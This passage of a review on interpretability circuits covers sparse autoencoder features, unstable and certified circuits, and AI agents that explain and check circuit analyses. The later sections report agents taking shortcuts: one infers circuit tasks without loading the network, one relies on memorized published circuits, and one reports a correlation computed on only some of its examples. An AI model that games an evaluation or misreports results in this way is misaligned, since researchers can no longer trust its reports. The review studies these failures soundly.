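| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The bottom two rows use the same search method, so the gain comes from the change of unit. That gain is stronger evidence for sparse autoencoders than people finding their features easier to label. In CLIP, a circuit of neurons performed barely better than a random circuit of features.

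The individual connections are less certain than these totals. When Kim and colleagues disabled a circuit's features in one layer, the activity of its features in later layers fell by only about 54 per cent on average, so nearly half of that activity came from elsewhere. For random circuits, the fall was 31 to 36 per cent.

In one circuit, the classifier recognises a Granny Smith apple by detecting green, then round shapes, then round fruit and finally the apple. Another circuit combines colour contrasts into lines and lines into curves, much as InceptionV1 does despite its very different architecture. A third shows that the classifier partly recognises freight cars by their graffiti. Disabling the spurious features found this way barely changed the network's accuracy, but made it better at telling real members of a category from photographs that contained only the misleading cue. A measure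 of this ability rose from 0.854 to 0.904.

The replacement model skips the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which do the computing. It shows that green and round features lead to an apple feature, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain how the components in between combine them. The OpenAI group understood this step in the curve detectors well enough to write working weights by hand, which nobody could do from the apple circuit.

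### Several circuits for one behaviour

Because automatic searches are fast, researchers can repeat them and compare the results, which hardly anyone could do when one circuit took months. The results often differ. When Żukowska and colleagues searched for the same category's circuit with different photographs, the overlap between circuits was 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of equal size each lack a quarter of the other's connections.

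Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, blame this on searches that pick up accidents of the examples. Their remedy is to run any search method 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random selection of the examples, and to keep only the components that almost always appear. If p is the chance of leaving out an example and τ is the share of runs in which a component has to appear, the result is certain, with 99.9 per cent confidence, to survive

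r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the set of examples. With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. The guarantee therefore covers adding, removing or replacing a single photograph. Larger sets of examples allow much stronger guarantees.

One experiment covered 100 ImageNet categories on ResNet-101, a convolutional network. Ordinary circuits recognised their own category 83 per cent of the time and used 70 per cent of the channels, while certified circuits reached 95 per cent with about 34 per cent of the channels. The ordinary circuit for digital watches included neurons for hands and wrists, which the certification procedure removed.

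Even these circuits are very large. The blocks of ResNet-101 have about 32,500 output channels, so a circuit that keeps 34 per cent of them has roughly 11,000 channels for one of the 1,000 categories. That is nearly twice the number of neurons in InceptionV1's main layers.

The accuracy figures also make it doubtful what such a circuit describes. The full network recognises only 78 per cent of these photographs, so the circuit does better than the network it is supposed to explain. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the network gets 7 per cent right and the certified circuits 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept itself. They may be right, but a circuit that accurately described this network would also fail on nearly all of those photographs. The score again counts only photographs of the circuit's own category, so a circuit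 that answers "crocodile" too readily scores higher.

The language results have less of this problem, because the full model was already right every time on the original tasks. These results come from testing GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The certified circuits were also right every time, with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than ordinary circuits.

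Makou and colleagues, who worked only on language models, offer a different explanation for unstable circuits. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and only the words changed, from rare to common. Rare words produced larger circuits in the four bigger models, and circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for words of different frequency. This looked like evidence that the models process rare words differently.

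Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band helped with words from the other bands almost as much as with words from their own, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them reappeared in all three extractions for their own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern. The tests did detect a difference in a task built to require two different mechanisms.

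The same computation can produce many different circuits, as in the example with two wheel detectors. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, so they shared only a little over half of their connections. Each had roughly 2,000 connections, which is a lot for a copying task. Extracting all the circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or ten hours per circuit.

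Researchers have also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look much better than they are. Many studies keep every output of a component if the circuit uses any one of them. In experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the search selected. Readers therefore can't learn much from a high faithfulness score unless they know which connections the test kept.

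A component may be unstable because it detects an accidental cue, such as wrists instead of watches, or because the network has a spare that does the same job. A researcher should remove the first kind, but removing the second hides part of the mechanism. If the search in the earlier example kept A in half of the runs and B in the other half, neither would appear often enough for certification, and the final circuit would contain windows but no wheels. The high accuracy of the certified circuits suggests that this is uncommon, but a researcher who wants to know everything the network uses has to keep the spares as well.

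### From a circuit to an explanation

A search like ACDC returns a list of components and connections. It might show that head 9 in layer 9 matters, but someone still has to work out what that head does and why the circuit gives the right answer. In 2026, researchers began giving this job to AI agents, so far mostly for language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one agent that finds features from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text" and another that explains them.

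In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits. The researchers already knew how these circuits worked because the networks had been trained to follow short programs. Their system, HYVE, observes a component, proposes what it does, then designs and runs an experiment that changes the component's activity. If the result contradicts the proposal, HYVE tries again, up to three times.

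The best model chose the right type of role for 79 per cent of the components, and another identified the whole circuit's task 83 per cent of the time. Detailed descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The circuits averaged only about two components each. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but designed experiments that did not fully test them, or wrote code that crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without errors.

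The researchers then used a more realistic circuit, with ten components that add three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of them correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at identifying the tasks of the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's activity was related to the answer.

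An agent can also get the right answer without doing the analysis. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the tasks as often as HYVE running on the same model. But it changed a component to test its effect in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

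*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes a related problem with an agent that was asked to explain six published circuits. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations came fairly close to the published ones. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step, did about as well. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.1, which had memorized at least one of the circuits, including the numbers of the individual heads. Its explanations became much worse when the researchers added enough noise to the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone.

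Some disagreements came from errors in the published explanations. One paper had described a head as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that in 150 texts the previous word got the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. They therefore tried a test that doesn't need a human answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of heads were better than random ones but on average worse than the experts'.

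### Checking the analyses

As agents produce more analyses, more results need checking, and agents can help with that too. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an interpretability study, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings hold for new examples or models. On 30 studies, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, the system agreed with human reviewers on more than 80 per cent of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures the reviewers had identified, and 51 that they had missed. The reviewers were three of the researchers on the project, and each study had only one reviewer, so a second might have caught some of those 51.

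The system needed to run the code, because its agreement with the reviewers fell to about 45 per cent on average when it could only read the report or the code. More than 90 per cent of the studies, by people as well as by agents, failed at least one reproducibility check, often because software was missing or code crashed. In one study, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model, but each attempt to reproduce it gave a different figure, such as 0.72. The agent had calculated the correlation on only some of its examples.
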